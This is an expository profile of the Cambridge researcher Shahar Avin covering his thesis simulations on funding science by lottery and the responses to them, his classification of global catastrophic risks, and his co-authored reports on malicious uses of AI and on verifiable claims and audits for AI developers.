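# Shahar Avin: career and work from software engineering and philosophy of science to AI governance

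## Education, engineering work and posts at Cambridge

Shahar Avin is a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where he studies ways to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Since about 2018, much of his work has been on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI.

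Avin was co-lead author of two reports that his University of Cambridge profile calls influential, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). He had earlier argued that funders should award some research grants by lottery. He also conceived Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the competition to develop advanced AI. In each case, institutions face much the same difficulty of having to act before anyone knows enough to be sure of acting well. Avin came to this problem through software and the philosophy of science.

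### Physics, software and a doctorate

Avin has an undergraduate degree in physics and philosophy, worked as a software engineer at Google and in startups, and did military service in Israel, according to *Shahar Avin*, a short profile from the Spanish foundation Fundación Bankinter. The profile doesn't name the university. The startups were at an early stage, and he worked for them in Israel and Cambridge, according to CSER's biography. Neither biography gives the dates of the engineering jobs, which of them came before his doctorate, or his reasons for turning to philosophy.

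He wrote his doctorate in Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science. His supervisors were Tim Lewens, a philosopher of biology, and Stephen John, who works on the philosophy of public health and science policy. In his thesis, *Breaking the grant cycle*, he argued for funding some science by lottery. Avin, who could already program, supported this argument by building computer simulations of different ways to award grants and comparing the results.

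The Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment's profile *Dr Shahar Avin*, from his early years at CSER, still lists software engineering and the philosophy of physics among his keywords, along with the philosophy of scientific institutions and the modelling of ways to reduce existential risk.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The idea for CSER dates from 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn told Price that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. Price later brought Tallinn together with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had long been interested in threats to humanity's future, and the three agreed to found a centre at Cambridge. Hebden (2015) tells this story in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* and dates the centre's first website to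 June 2012. Price described the goal as writing a metaphorical manual for managing such risks. He and his colleagues filled the advisory board with eminent scientists, including Stephen Hawking, because they expected outsiders to find the subject flaky.

The centre's work covers AI, engineered and natural diseases, damage to the global environment and the management of extreme technological risk in general. CSER describes its subject as risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. This is somewhat wider than the definition above, since a civilisation might collapse and later recover.

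A CSER seminar in March 2015 illustrates the arguments its researchers deal with. Virologists had made the bird flu virus H5N1 able to spread through the air between ferrets, to learn which mutations would make it dangerous to people. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch multiplied the small chance of an accidental release by the possible death toll, which might exceed a billion, and concluded that a year of this research in one laboratory was equivalent to at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, a co-author of the original H5N1 study, replied that without such work governments could not tell whether to spend millions preparing for a pandemic that might arise naturally. According to Hebden, Lipsitch considered the research too dangerous even if his figure were a thousand times too high.

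At that time CSER had no offices and hardly any staff. It had raised money for three postdoctoral researchers, who were to start by summer 2015. Hebden does not name them, and Avin's biographies give no starting date. He was at the centre by September 2017, when he recorded an interview that CSER announced in *Shahar Avin on NonProphets podcast* (2017). Its topics included the prospects for general AI, the danger of an arms race and the reasons for funding science by lottery.

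He was a postdoctoral research associate in those years, according to CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities. He studied how to get people to adopt known ways of reducing a risk, particularly where, as in the bird flu dispute, uncertainty is high and the parties have conflicting interests.

Avin mixed anthropological methods with agent-based models. Anthropologists watch and interview people in the places where they live or work. An agent-based model is a computer program in which many simulated individuals each follow simple rules, so that a researcher can see their combined effect. In a hypothetical case, interviews might reveal that laboratory staff skip a slow safety check when a deadline is near. A model could then show how the number of accidents changes when hundreds of laboratories do the same, and whether a fine or a longer deadline would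 help more. CSER's biography of Avin mentions both methods but no specific model that resulted from them.

### A classification of global catastrophes

The clearest product of this early period is *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a paper Avin wrote with five colleagues, including Rees, that sets out a scheme for sorting catastrophes. According to CSER's entry for the paper, the group presented it at the centre's 2016 conference and then published it in a special issue of the journal *Futures*. It appeared there in 2018, and a collection of work on global risk reprinted it in 2024.

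The paper defines a global catastrophic risk as a scenario that could kill a significant portion of the human population and might leave the survivors more vulnerable to later threats. The term covers more than existential risk. A war that killed a quarter of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, start from a gap in earlier research. Specialists had mostly traced one scenario at a time, from an event such as an asteroid impact to mass death, and each scenario tended to belong to one discipline. The paper instead breaks every scenario into the same components:

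- **Critical system:** a system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples range from the cells and organs of the body to the food supply.
- **Global spread mechanism:** the route by which a local failure becomes a worldwide one. A regional crop failure, for example, falls far short of a global catastrophe unless something carries it further.
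- **Prevention and mitigation failure:** the human shortcoming that lets the disaster start or grow, whether it lies with individuals, with institutions or with relations between states.

In a pandemic that begins with an accident in a research laboratory, the critical systems include the human body. The disease spreads because the pathogen copies itself, infected people travel around the world through airports and other transit hubs, and air and water can disperse it. Possible failures include a worker who lacked skill or misjudged the danger, a laboratory with too few staff or with incentives that rewarded speed over care, and authorities who did not monitor the laboratory or enforce their own rules.

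The account of failures makes this more than a relabelling. A pandemic that began because governments spent too little on watching for disease in animals could attack the same organs and travel through the same airports as one that began in a laboratory. The two would look alike on the first two components, but better laboratory inspection would prevent only the second. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident were also meant to promote it, and Avin and colleagues conclude that this arrangement was bound to produce conflicts of interest. Avin later returned to the question of who should check the work of a powerful industry when he wrote about AI developers.

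Avin and colleagues illustrate the scheme by placing eight scenarios in a grid of critical systems against spread mechanisms. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars have different causes, but each could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. A planner who considers them separately may fund efforts to deflect asteroids or dismantle warheads and overlook a measure that would help after any of them, such as producing food without photosynthesis. A second grid shows which combinations of system and mechanism each of six ways of reducing risk would address. Avin and colleagues also suggest that officials facing a new threat could use the scheme to identify which disciplines they need, and that researchers could use it to find combinations nobody has studied.

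The grid's colours show how many scenarios fall in each cell but not how likely they are, so a cell with three remote dangers stands out more than a cell with one probable danger. Avin and colleagues partly concede this weakness, accepting that a measure does not deserve priority merely because it bears on several risks, since probability, cost and effectiveness also matter. They also admit that even an exhaustive search of the grid would not rule out surprises.

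The paper has no grid for failures of prevention, because including them would split each scenario into many finer ones and make the table hard to produce. These failures, the reasons people and institutions do not act on what they know, are the part of the scheme closest to Avin's own research, but they are the least developed part of the paper. Avin and colleagues proposed that experts in many fields fill in and update the classification together, as in an online encyclopaedia. The paper does not test whether decision-makers choose better with the classification than without it.

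The paper lists limits on human contact during a pandemic among its six ways of reducing risk, and identifies how society would function under such limits as a question that deserved more attention. These limits became very familiar when COVID-19 arrived about two years after publication. The example suggests that the scheme can direct attention to useful questions, though it was hardly a prediction, since public health officials had known of the measure for generations.

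### The turn to AI, and outside roles

The newest item in Scarela's *Dr. Shahar Avin*, an undated biography from his postdoctoral years, is research on how AI and machine learning affect security, the environment and the stability of larger systems. Avin does not explain the change of emphasis in these biographies. His circumstances may have contributed, since CSER had been concerned about AI from the start and few of the other philosophers there are likely to have worked as software engineers at Google. In 2017 he also visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and took part in a small role-play about the future of AI. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* cites that visit as the inspiration for the game.

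By the winter of 2018–19, AI took up much of his time. According to CSER's six-month report from spring 2019, he led workshops with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on how machine learning might change propaganda and information campaigns. He also gave a keynote at a conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico. By then he had run more than a dozen exercises in which participants, some from leading AI laboratories, explored possible futures. In April 2019 he co-led a workshop on ways to build trust in AI development, the subject of the 2020 report.

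He and his CSER colleague Haydn Belfield also sent comments to the European Union's expert group on AI, which was drafting ethics guidelines. CSER says in its report that the comments helped influence the final guidelines and, through them, behaviour across Europe. It cites no passage that changed as a result, so this is best taken as CSER's own estimate.

Outside CSER, Avin served as an ethics adviser to the Machine Intelligence Garage, a British programme that supported AI startups, and worked with several startups in Israel and the UK. His University of Cambridge profile gives no dates for these roles. It lists workshops, agent-based models and "frequently asking naive questions" among his working methods. He has been a trustee of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs Intelligence Rising, since 7 October 2022, according to the Charity Commission's register for England and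 Wales.

On 22 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, UK ministers announced up to £8.5 million in research grants. They said Avin would join the government's AI Safety Institute on temporary secondment from his Cambridge post, to lead the grants programme with Christopher Summerfield, one of the institute's research directors. The government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, describes Avin as a senior research associate at CSER who had previously worked at Google. CSER also announced the secondment, but neither announcement gives its length.

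The grants were for "systemic AI safety". The AI Security Institute (its name since February 2025) uses this term for research on the wider risks that arise when a society uses AI, beyond what any single model can do. For instance, a project might try to limit the spread of fake images by changing the platforms that carry them rather than the models that generate them. The institute suggested that applicants study, among other topics, which societal systems advanced AI is most likely to affect, and cited "Avin et al., 2018", almost certainly the classification paper. Since Avin led the programme, the citation is weak evidence that others had taken up the scheme, but it connects his earliest work at CSER with his work in government.

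More than 300 applications came in for seed grants of up to £200,000 each. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut them to a shortlist of 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute picked 20, for a first-round total of at most £4 million. The account mentions no random draw, so a programme under Avin, who wrote his thesis on funding lotteries, chose its projects by expert judgement. That may not have been his decision, because two public funding bodies ran the evaluation.

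Avin is now an Assistant Research Professor at CSER. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, the Cambridge institute to which the centre belongs, gave him that title on his page, *Shahar Avin*, as of May 2026, and also gives it on its staff list, *People*. His University of Cambridge profile still listed him as a senior research associate in July 2026, but the institute's pages are more reliable because they come from his own department and the other profile mentions no work later than 2020. The government used the older title in May 2024, so he probably received the new one in the two years after that. None of these Cambridge pages lists a job outside the university. He was still a trustee in May 2026, one of three listed on OpenCharities, a website that republishes the charity register.

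## The case for funding some science by lottery

Public funders choose most research projects by grant peer review. Scientists submit proposals, other scientists rate them, and the funder pays for the best-rated ones until the money runs out. Avin argued in *Breaking the grant cycle* that reviewers cannot know enough about a project's promise to choose well, because many factors determine its eventual value and they change quickly. He concluded that in a significant subset of cases, a lottery would choose better projects than reviewers would.

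Avin gives an example from the discovery of DNA's structure in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. Erwin Chargaff's findings affected how valuable an experiment by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase appeared, and that experiment affected the significance of James Watson and Francis Crick's work. A panel judging any of these projects a few years earlier would have had to guess at results nobody had yet obtained.

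The argument belongs to an older dispute. In 1962 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi divided a project's merit into scientific value, plausibility and originality, and observed that the more original an idea is, the harder it is to tell whether it is plausible. Peer review will therefore occasionally reject a brilliant proposal. Polanyi accepted that loss in order to keep out "cranks and dabblers". The philosopher Donald Gillies, one of Avin's thesis examiners, favoured random selection because funding a bad idea wastes one grant, while rejecting a great one may lose far more.

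Who is right depends on how often reviewers reject valuable original work and how much is lost each time. Both are very hard to measure because most rejected projects never happen. Avin therefore used a simulation, where the programmer knows the value of every project, including those that nobody carries out.

### How the simulation works

Avin adapted a model that the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published in 2009. Their epistemic landscape represents a research field as a surface divided into tiles. Each tile is a possible project, its height is the value of the result, and neighbouring tiles are similar projects. Avin added a central funder, whereas scientists in earlier models of this kind chose their own projects.

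The program starts with a flat grid and places hills of random height and width at random spots. It then scatters scientists across the grid, each with a grant of two to seven years. When a grant ends, the program adds the height of the scientist's tile to a running total for the whole field, and the scientist applies to move to the highest adjacent tile. Scientists move only short distances because a distant project would require new equipment and new habits of work.

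Each simulated year, the scientists whose grants have ended compete with newcomers who appear at random places. The funder awards as many grants as have just ended, and the losers leave the simulation. Avin compared four rules for choosing the winners:

- *best*: the funder picks the highest tiles on the whole landscape. No real funder could do this, so the rule serves as a benchmark.
- *best_visible*: the funder discards every proposal too unlike past or present work for reviewers to assess, then picks the highest of the rest. This stands for peer review.
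- *lotto*: the funder draws winners at random.
- *oldboys*: the funder renews every grant and admits no newcomers.

Under *best_visible*, reviewers can see two tiles in each direction from any project that someone has started. Avin based this range on an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that review scores drop steeply once more than about 70% of a proposal's key terms are new to the literature. A project three tiles from earlier work would be roughly that novel. In one respect the rule makes peer review look better than it is, since it assumes that the panel knows everything that any scientist in the field knows.

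The heights also change during a run. A completed project's height drops to zero, because repeating a discovery adds little. A major discovery, worth at least 70% of the landscape's maximum, lowers the value of similar projects nearby because they are now less novel. It also adds a new hill at a random location, representing a new avenue of research.

On a landscape of 150 × 150 tiles (22,500 in total), Avin's ratios of one hill per 100 tiles and one scientist per 200 give 225 hills and about 112 scientists. If grants average five years, about 22 scientists finish their grants each year. They compete with about 90 newcomers for 22 new grants, so about one application in five succeeds, which is close to the rate at many real funders.

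Each project makes 21 tiles visible, so at the start reviewers can see at most about a tenth of the landscape. Only about nine of the 90 newcomers will have proposals they can assess. Even if all nine win, at least 13 of the 22 grants go to established scientists, who would win only four or five under *lotto*.

### What the simulation found

Avin ran each rule five times for 50 simulated years and compared the average totals. In an earlier version of the paper, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, *lotto* did slightly worse than *best_visible* and *oldboys* on a 50 × 50 landscape, but far better than both on a 500 × 500 one. Reviewers can see much of the small landscape, so a new hill will probably appear within their view. On the large one, a new hill usually appears where nobody has worked, and only a newcomer who happens to start nearby can reach it.

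In that version the number of scientists grew more slowly than the number of tiles, so the large landscape also had fewer scientists per tile. Avin later kept the density of scientists fixed, and *lotto* still did much better than *best_visible* on large landscapes. The choice of rule began to matter at about 100 × 100 tiles. Avin argues that this size is realistic because 10,000 possible proposals seems, if anything, too few for a topic as broad as new cancer therapies. That is plausible, but it is an intuition, and there is no obvious way to count the possible proposals in a real field.

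He also tested a partial lottery, *triage*, which combines expert judgement with a random draw. The funder gives half the grants to the best proposals that reviewers can see and awards the other half at random among those they cannot. On the 150 × 150 landscape, *lotto* beat *best_visible* when reviewers could see two or three tiles. Peer review improved as reviewers saw farther, but *triage* still outperformed it at four or five tiles.

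When completed projects lost their value but nothing else changed, the benchmark, *best*, came first, as expected. The most surprising result came with all three kinds of change on a large landscape, where *lotto* and *triage* did about as well as *best*. As the thesis claims, knowing exactly what each project was currently worth brought little advantage, presumably because many of the values had changed by the time the grants ended.

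This part of the model also depends most on its author's choices. Two of the three changes lower the value of work close to existing projects, and the third adds value elsewhere, often far away. Avin acknowledges that this favours rules that keep bringing in new people, and that researchers still need to establish how often such changes happen and how large they are.

Avin lists other simplifications in the model. All the scientists are equally skilled, so the results don't extend to funders such as the Wellcome Trust that choose people rather than projects. The model also omits the know-how and equipment that a team builds up over successive grants, which would count in favour of renewing them. The simulated scientists share nothing until a grant ends. He concludes that nobody should base policy directly on a single idealised model.

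### From the model to a policy

Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, added evidence from real funders, including a study by Graves and colleagues of the scores that reviewers gave to 2,705 proposals at Australia's main medical research funder in 2009. For each proposal, Graves and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of scores from those its panel had given, to see how easily a slightly different panel might have reached a different decision. About 9% of proposals won funding every time, 61% never did, and 29% won in some draws but not others.

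Applying also took a lot of time. Herbert and colleagues estimated that applicants to the same funder spent 550 working years on proposals for the March 2012 funding round, time worth about 14% of the money on offer. Applicants who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to get funded.

Avin's plan follows the pattern in the Australian results. Applicants would write short proposals. A panel would fund those of known high merit, about 10%, and reject those of known low merit, about 50–60%. The rest, including any proposal too unfamiliar for the panel to assess, would enter a public draw. He responds to the worry that people would submit careless proposals and waste the winnings by arguing that this can already happen and that funders could use annual reports and spot checks. He would not use a lottery for very expensive projects, for urgent questions such as research during an epidemic,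 for fields that scientists have almost fully explored, or for work that only a few people have the skill to do.

The microbiologists Fang and Casadevall had reached a similar idea by different reasoning. In *Research Funding* (2016), they proposed that reviewers select the meritorious applications and a computer draw the winners from those. A funder with money for one application in ten might admit the top 20–30% to the draw. The important difference is that Avin would let a strange proposal into the draw because reviewers cannot judge it, while Fang and Casadevall would require reviewers to approve it first.

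This matters because the borderline proposals are probably not the novel ones. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers disagreed no more about unfamiliar proposals than about familiar ones, but scored the unfamiliar ones lower. A draw among borderline proposals may therefore be fair and cheap but still miss the projects that gave *lotto* its advantage in the simulation.

### Objections

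Some statisticians objected to Conall Boyle's earlier proposal to use lotteries in school admissions, and their objection also applies to grants. Even if scores contain random error, the candidate with the higher score is still more likely to be the better one, so a funder who replaces scores with a draw throws information away. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, an essay in a series on science funding, supports this with evidence that peer review predicts the later impact of research substantially better than chance, especially for the most influential papers, though far from perfectly. Avin went too far in 2018 when he wrote that there was no evidence that grant scores are reliable in any range.

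The best reply is that the argument depends on reviewers' errors being random. If reviewers consistently mark down novel work, averaging more scores will not correct the bias, while a lottery at least gives such work a chance. This reply supports a partial lottery, in which reviewers still decide the clear cases, but gives little support to a full one.

Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, doubts that many projects are too isolated to assess, because research activities form a dense network in which one technique or question serves several fields. For example, when George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied how genes relate to enzymes, they chose to work with vitamins that also interested food companies. Experts from enough fields could have seen several reasons to value the project. Bedessem would therefore let all researchers, and possibly members of the public, vote for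 the projects they want funded.

This fairly corrects the picture of scientists as lone explorers on empty ground. But it shows only that someone might be able to compare the projects, and a funder needs a practical way to collect that knowledge. Thousands of voters would have to read proposals outside their own fields, which could easily cost more than the panels. Bedessem also concedes that some rare subjects, which Gillies and Avin most wanted to protect, might disappear if researchers in other fields were not convinced of their worth.

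The most damaging criticism comes from another simulation, in Sakamoto's *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (2023). Sakamoto points out that scientists in Avin's model disappear after one failed application and that random newcomers replace them. In reality, most young researchers train in existing laboratories and start on topics close to their supervisors'. Avin's assumptions therefore give the lottery an unrealistically large supply of new ideas.

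Sakamoto built a more general model to compare lotteries with baseline funding, which gives every scientist a small regular sum. In the model, twenty scientists share a budget. Part of it goes to the five who achieved most in the previous round, and the rest goes either to five scientists chosen by lottery or equally to all 20. Anyone who does no research for two rounds in a row leaves.

Turnover is much higher under the lottery than under baseline funding. If α is the chance that a scientist does no research in a given round, Sakamoto's formula gives an expected stay of (1 + α)/α² rounds. Suppose 40% of the money goes to the top five and our scientist is not one of them. Under the lottery, 15 of the 20 scientists draw nothing, so α is about 0.75 and the expected stay is about three rounds. Under baseline funding, each scientist can afford 1.5 projects a round on average, so α is about 0.22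 and the expected stay is about 25 rounds, which may be long enough to cross the low ground to another hill.

When fewer than a fifth of newcomers came from other disciplines, baseline funding clearly did better than the lottery. Above that level, the lottery had a slight advantage. When none did, the lottery slowed the field's progress, which was greatest if the funder gave all the money to the top five. Sakamoto averaged 1,000 runs for each setting, while Avin averaged five.

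This criticism can be partly answered. Sakamoto assumes that the amount of research depends only on the total money, however thinly the funder spreads it, and admits that very small sums might pay for no research at all. The simulated lottery also takes place every round, whereas a real grant may last for years. Still, Sakamoto's results make it hard to treat the size of *lotto*'s lead in Avin's simulation as an estimate of a real lottery's advantage. Both models show a benefit from mixing competitive funding with money that does not depend on past success, at least in fields that outsiders can enter.

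### Lotteries in practice

*Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018), by Avin, compares three funders that were using random draws to support novel ideas by 2017. The Health Research Council of New Zealand launched its Explorer Grants in 2013. In 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation added a draw to its "Experiment!" grants, and New Zealand's Science for Technological Innovation challenge added one to its Seed Projects.

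*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes the Explorer Grants as a two-step partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals without ranking the others and a draw decides among those that remain. Sakamoto notes that Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, found no change in the time people spent on proposals after a lottery was introduced. Applicants still have to pass the reviewers, so they may prepare as carefully as before.

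The Volkswagen Foundation's design is more informative because it used both a jury and a lottery in the same scheme. According to *To fund or not to fund?*, a jury read anonymous proposals, rejected those that weren't good enough and chose the ones it found most convincing. The foundation's legal officer then supervised a draw among the other good proposals. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* reports that an evaluation found more women and early-career researchers among the grantees, and no difference in the number of publications or patent applications between grantees chosen by the jury and those chosen by lottery.

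So the jury's favourites did no better on these measures than proposals it had judged only good enough. That supports using a draw once a panel has removed the weak proposals. It is little evidence on whether lotteries lead to more breakthroughs, since these are rare and a revolutionary paper adds no more to a publication count than an unremarkable one.

Britain's largest test is at the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, which began using a partial lottery for its Small Research Grants in 2022. The grants pay up to £10,000 towards a project's expenses. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) describes how academics check that each proposal meets a high standard and a draw then picks the winners. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate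 of 19%.

Before the trial, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. Both shares rose in the first three years. If the draw had only removed bias from the final choice, the share of awards could have risen to about 13%. Any larger increase would have to come mainly from a change in who applied, perhaps because people who expected reviewers to reject them now thought it worth applying. The academy's chief executive also reported that rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The academy compares the years before and after the change, so other causes could explain some of these effects.

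Another German scheme holds the draw before peer review, so reviewers read only the proposals that are drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, an observational study of the scheme, found more women among those funded and a lower estimated cost, and both applicants and reviewers considered the method acceptable. The funder can also fix the number of reviews in advance by deciding how many proposals to draw.

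The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties, according to SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age*. By early 2025, two of the largest funders, the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council, had explored partial lotteries without adopting one. One concern is that the public and scientists might lose trust in a system where funding appears to depend on luck rather than merit.

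Most of these trials have measured who wins, what the process costs and how applicants feel about it. Avin originally claimed that lotteries would lead to more valuable discoveries, a claim that takes much longer to test. The British Academy (2025) has extended its trial to 2028 to study longer-term research outcomes.

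## Reports and views on governing AI

In February 2017, while he was still writing about research lotteries, Avin co-chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. His co-chair was Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their collaboration later produced two long reports, one on attackers who use AI and one on how outsiders can check AI developers' claims.

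### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

On the first day of the workshop, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. Participants also split into groups to discuss possible attacks and then defences. A smaller group met on the second day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others drafted a report from these discussions and later research, then circulated it to the participants and outside experts.

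*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers only deliberate attacks, and only technology that had already been demonstrated or was plausible within five years. It leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and races in which developers neglect safety. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic.

Much of their argument is about the cost of labour. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal sends a message designed to deceive one particular person. A criminal who studies each victim can write only a few such messages a day, while one who sends the same crude message to a million people will fool very few of them. A program that does both the research and the writing removes this trade-off, so criminals can target people who were previously not worth their time.

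The report sorts threats into three domains of security. Digital security covers spear phishing, automated hacking and attacks on AI systems themselves, such as slipping false examples into the data they learn from. Physical security covers drones and other machines, including attacks that no human team could steer, such as a swarm of thousands of tiny drones. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video. In this domain, the authors worried most about authoritarian states, many of which could already collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford to use it efficiently.

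Brundage and colleagues expected people to be harder to protect than computers. A software company can repair a flaw for all its users with one update, but no such update can make people less ready to believe a convincing fake. Their overall assessment gives no probabilities, so it is hard to score as a forecast. They admitted that they still disagreed about many things, but argued that this was no reason to delay precautions.

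The report makes four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should consider misuse when they choose what to work on, the field should borrow proven methods from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. One of those methods is red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The report favours identifying measures worth studying over making detailed proposals that might not work. That is reasonable in a first survey, but it makes it hard to tell whether anyone has followed the advice.

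AI researchers usually published their methods and often their code, which let others build on the work but gave attackers the same tools. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, and whether companies could let customers use a system without giving them its technical details. They cited as a model the debate over making viruses more dangerous in order to study them, the subject of CSER's 2015 seminar on bird flu. They also warned that a company might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping commercial secrets. Outsiders would then have even less evidence for judging the company's claims about its own conduct.

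### Toward Trustworthy AI Development

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) addressed that difficulty in the second report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Over 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, they noted, but outsiders could rarely tell whether anyone kept to them. They pointed out that airline passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technology that make flying safe, not on an aircraft manufacturer's publicity about safety.

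The report has 59 authors. Brundage, Avin, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger led it and contributed equally. The other authors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

Its central idea is the verifiable claim, a statement by an AI developer about its systems or conduct that outsiders can check against evidence. "We delete customers' recordings within 30 days" is verifiable if somebody can inspect the servers, whereas "We care about privacy" is not. Checking also matters between competitors, because a company willing to spend three more months on testing may not do so if it suspects that its rivals are skipping theirs.

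The authors propose ten mechanisms: four institutional, three in software and three in hardware. Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system for reading chest X-rays and claims that it tested the current version on patients of every age group before release. A hospital cannot check this itself, because the X-rays are confidential and the model is a trade secret. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer examines the private material and tells the hospital only whether the claim is true.

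The auditor needs an audit trail for this, a log of how the developer designed, trained, tested and ran the system. In the X-ray example, it would show which version the company tested, on which images, and whether anyone changed the model afterwards. If engineers retrained the model after the test, the claim is false even though the test took place. Nuclear power and other industries already had standards for such records in 2020, but AI had none. The report recommended that standards bodies write standards for AI and publish them free of charge.

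A log is of little use if the company leaves things out, and measuring computing power offers a way to notice. A chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second, so an auditor can compare what a company's chips could have done with what its records say they did. Imagine a company with 10,000 chips, each of which can perform 10^15 operations per second and is busy 40% of the time. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform

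10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

If the records account for only 1.5 × 10^25, the auditor has good reason to ask about the rest. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed experiments or work for customers, or it may be a model the company never mentioned.

Developers had no standard way to report how much computing a project used. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, and a project that starts from an existing model benefits from computing that someone else has already done. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked one or more laboratories to try a thorough count for a single project rather than calling for a general requirement.

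They also left open who should pay the auditors. A company that hires its own auditor can drop one that reports bad news, a conflict of interest similar to the one Avin and his co-authors had described in Japan's nuclear industry. The report suggests that reputation can help, as in accounting, where firms prefer to hire credible auditors. It formally recommends only that a task force study how to conduct and fund audits.

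The report concedes that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about most. An auditor can confirm the X-ray system's error rate on a given set of images, but not that the system is safe in general. A bigger weakness is that developers can choose which claims to make. A developer might invite an auditor to confirm that it encrypts customers' data, but say nothing about whether its model helps people write malicious software. The report accepts that governments will have to require evidence on important claims.

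Two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI, and a third had done part of the work there. They knew what a developer could realistically do, but they may have favoured measures that developers would accept.

### The article in *Science*

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) condensed and updated the report for the journal *Science*. Avin was the first of 12 authors. The paper keeps seven of the report's ten mechanisms and leaves out the three on hardware.

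The article is firmer than the report about when an audit deserves trust. Auditors need strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns, and developers must face real consequences for failing an audit. The article also distinguishes trust in a product, which depends mainly on whether it works reliably, from trust in people, which also depends on their motives. The proposed mechanisms mostly don't address motives. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, but not whether it will still want to do so next year.

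Avin and colleagues describe sharing AI incidents as a collective action problem. Every developer would benefit from learning about the others' failures, but the first to publish its own damages its reputation while its rivals stay silent. Until the law requires reports from everyone, a trusted third party could collect them and remove the names. This would also reduce the risk that developers break competition law by exchanging information directly.

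Twitter had already tried one of these mechanisms in July 2021, when it offered rewards to researchers who could find bias in the program that cropped its users' images. The European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors. The article cites it as an example of regulation that these mechanisms would make possible.

### Collaborators and later papers

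Brundage and Belfield worked with Avin on both reports and the *Science* article, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a CSER colleague, co-wrote the reports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin also wrote a report with Elizabeth Seger and others on threats to informed decision-making in democracies, a subject closely related to political security, which the 2018 report covers.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to measure intelligence, worked with Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh on more technical papers. One surveys the characteristics of AI systems that matter for safety, and another connects kinds of AI with the safety problems they raise. Brundage joined them for a paper on neglected dimensions of AI progress.

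Avin also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) with 20 others. The paper distinguished tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as hacking, from tests of whether it is inclined to use them for harm. Developers need both, because a model that isn't inclined to do harm may still help a person who is. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) returned to hardware, which the *Science* article had left out. Its 19 authors included Belfield, Brundage and Avin.

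### Avin's own views on regulation

The reports have so many authors that it is hard to tell what any one of them thinks. In a 2022 interview on the podcast The Inside View, Avin emphasized compulsion more than the reports do, partly because he doubted that companies published their most advanced research.

Avin argued that governments must regulate AI before it starts to transform the world from month to month, just as safety rules for explosives have to come before the explosion. He acknowledged the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments that act early don't know enough about a technology to regulate it well, but those that wait may find it too entrenched to change. He proposed starting with governments' existing concerns, such as bias and privacy, and writing rules that officials could quickly update as new risks appeared.

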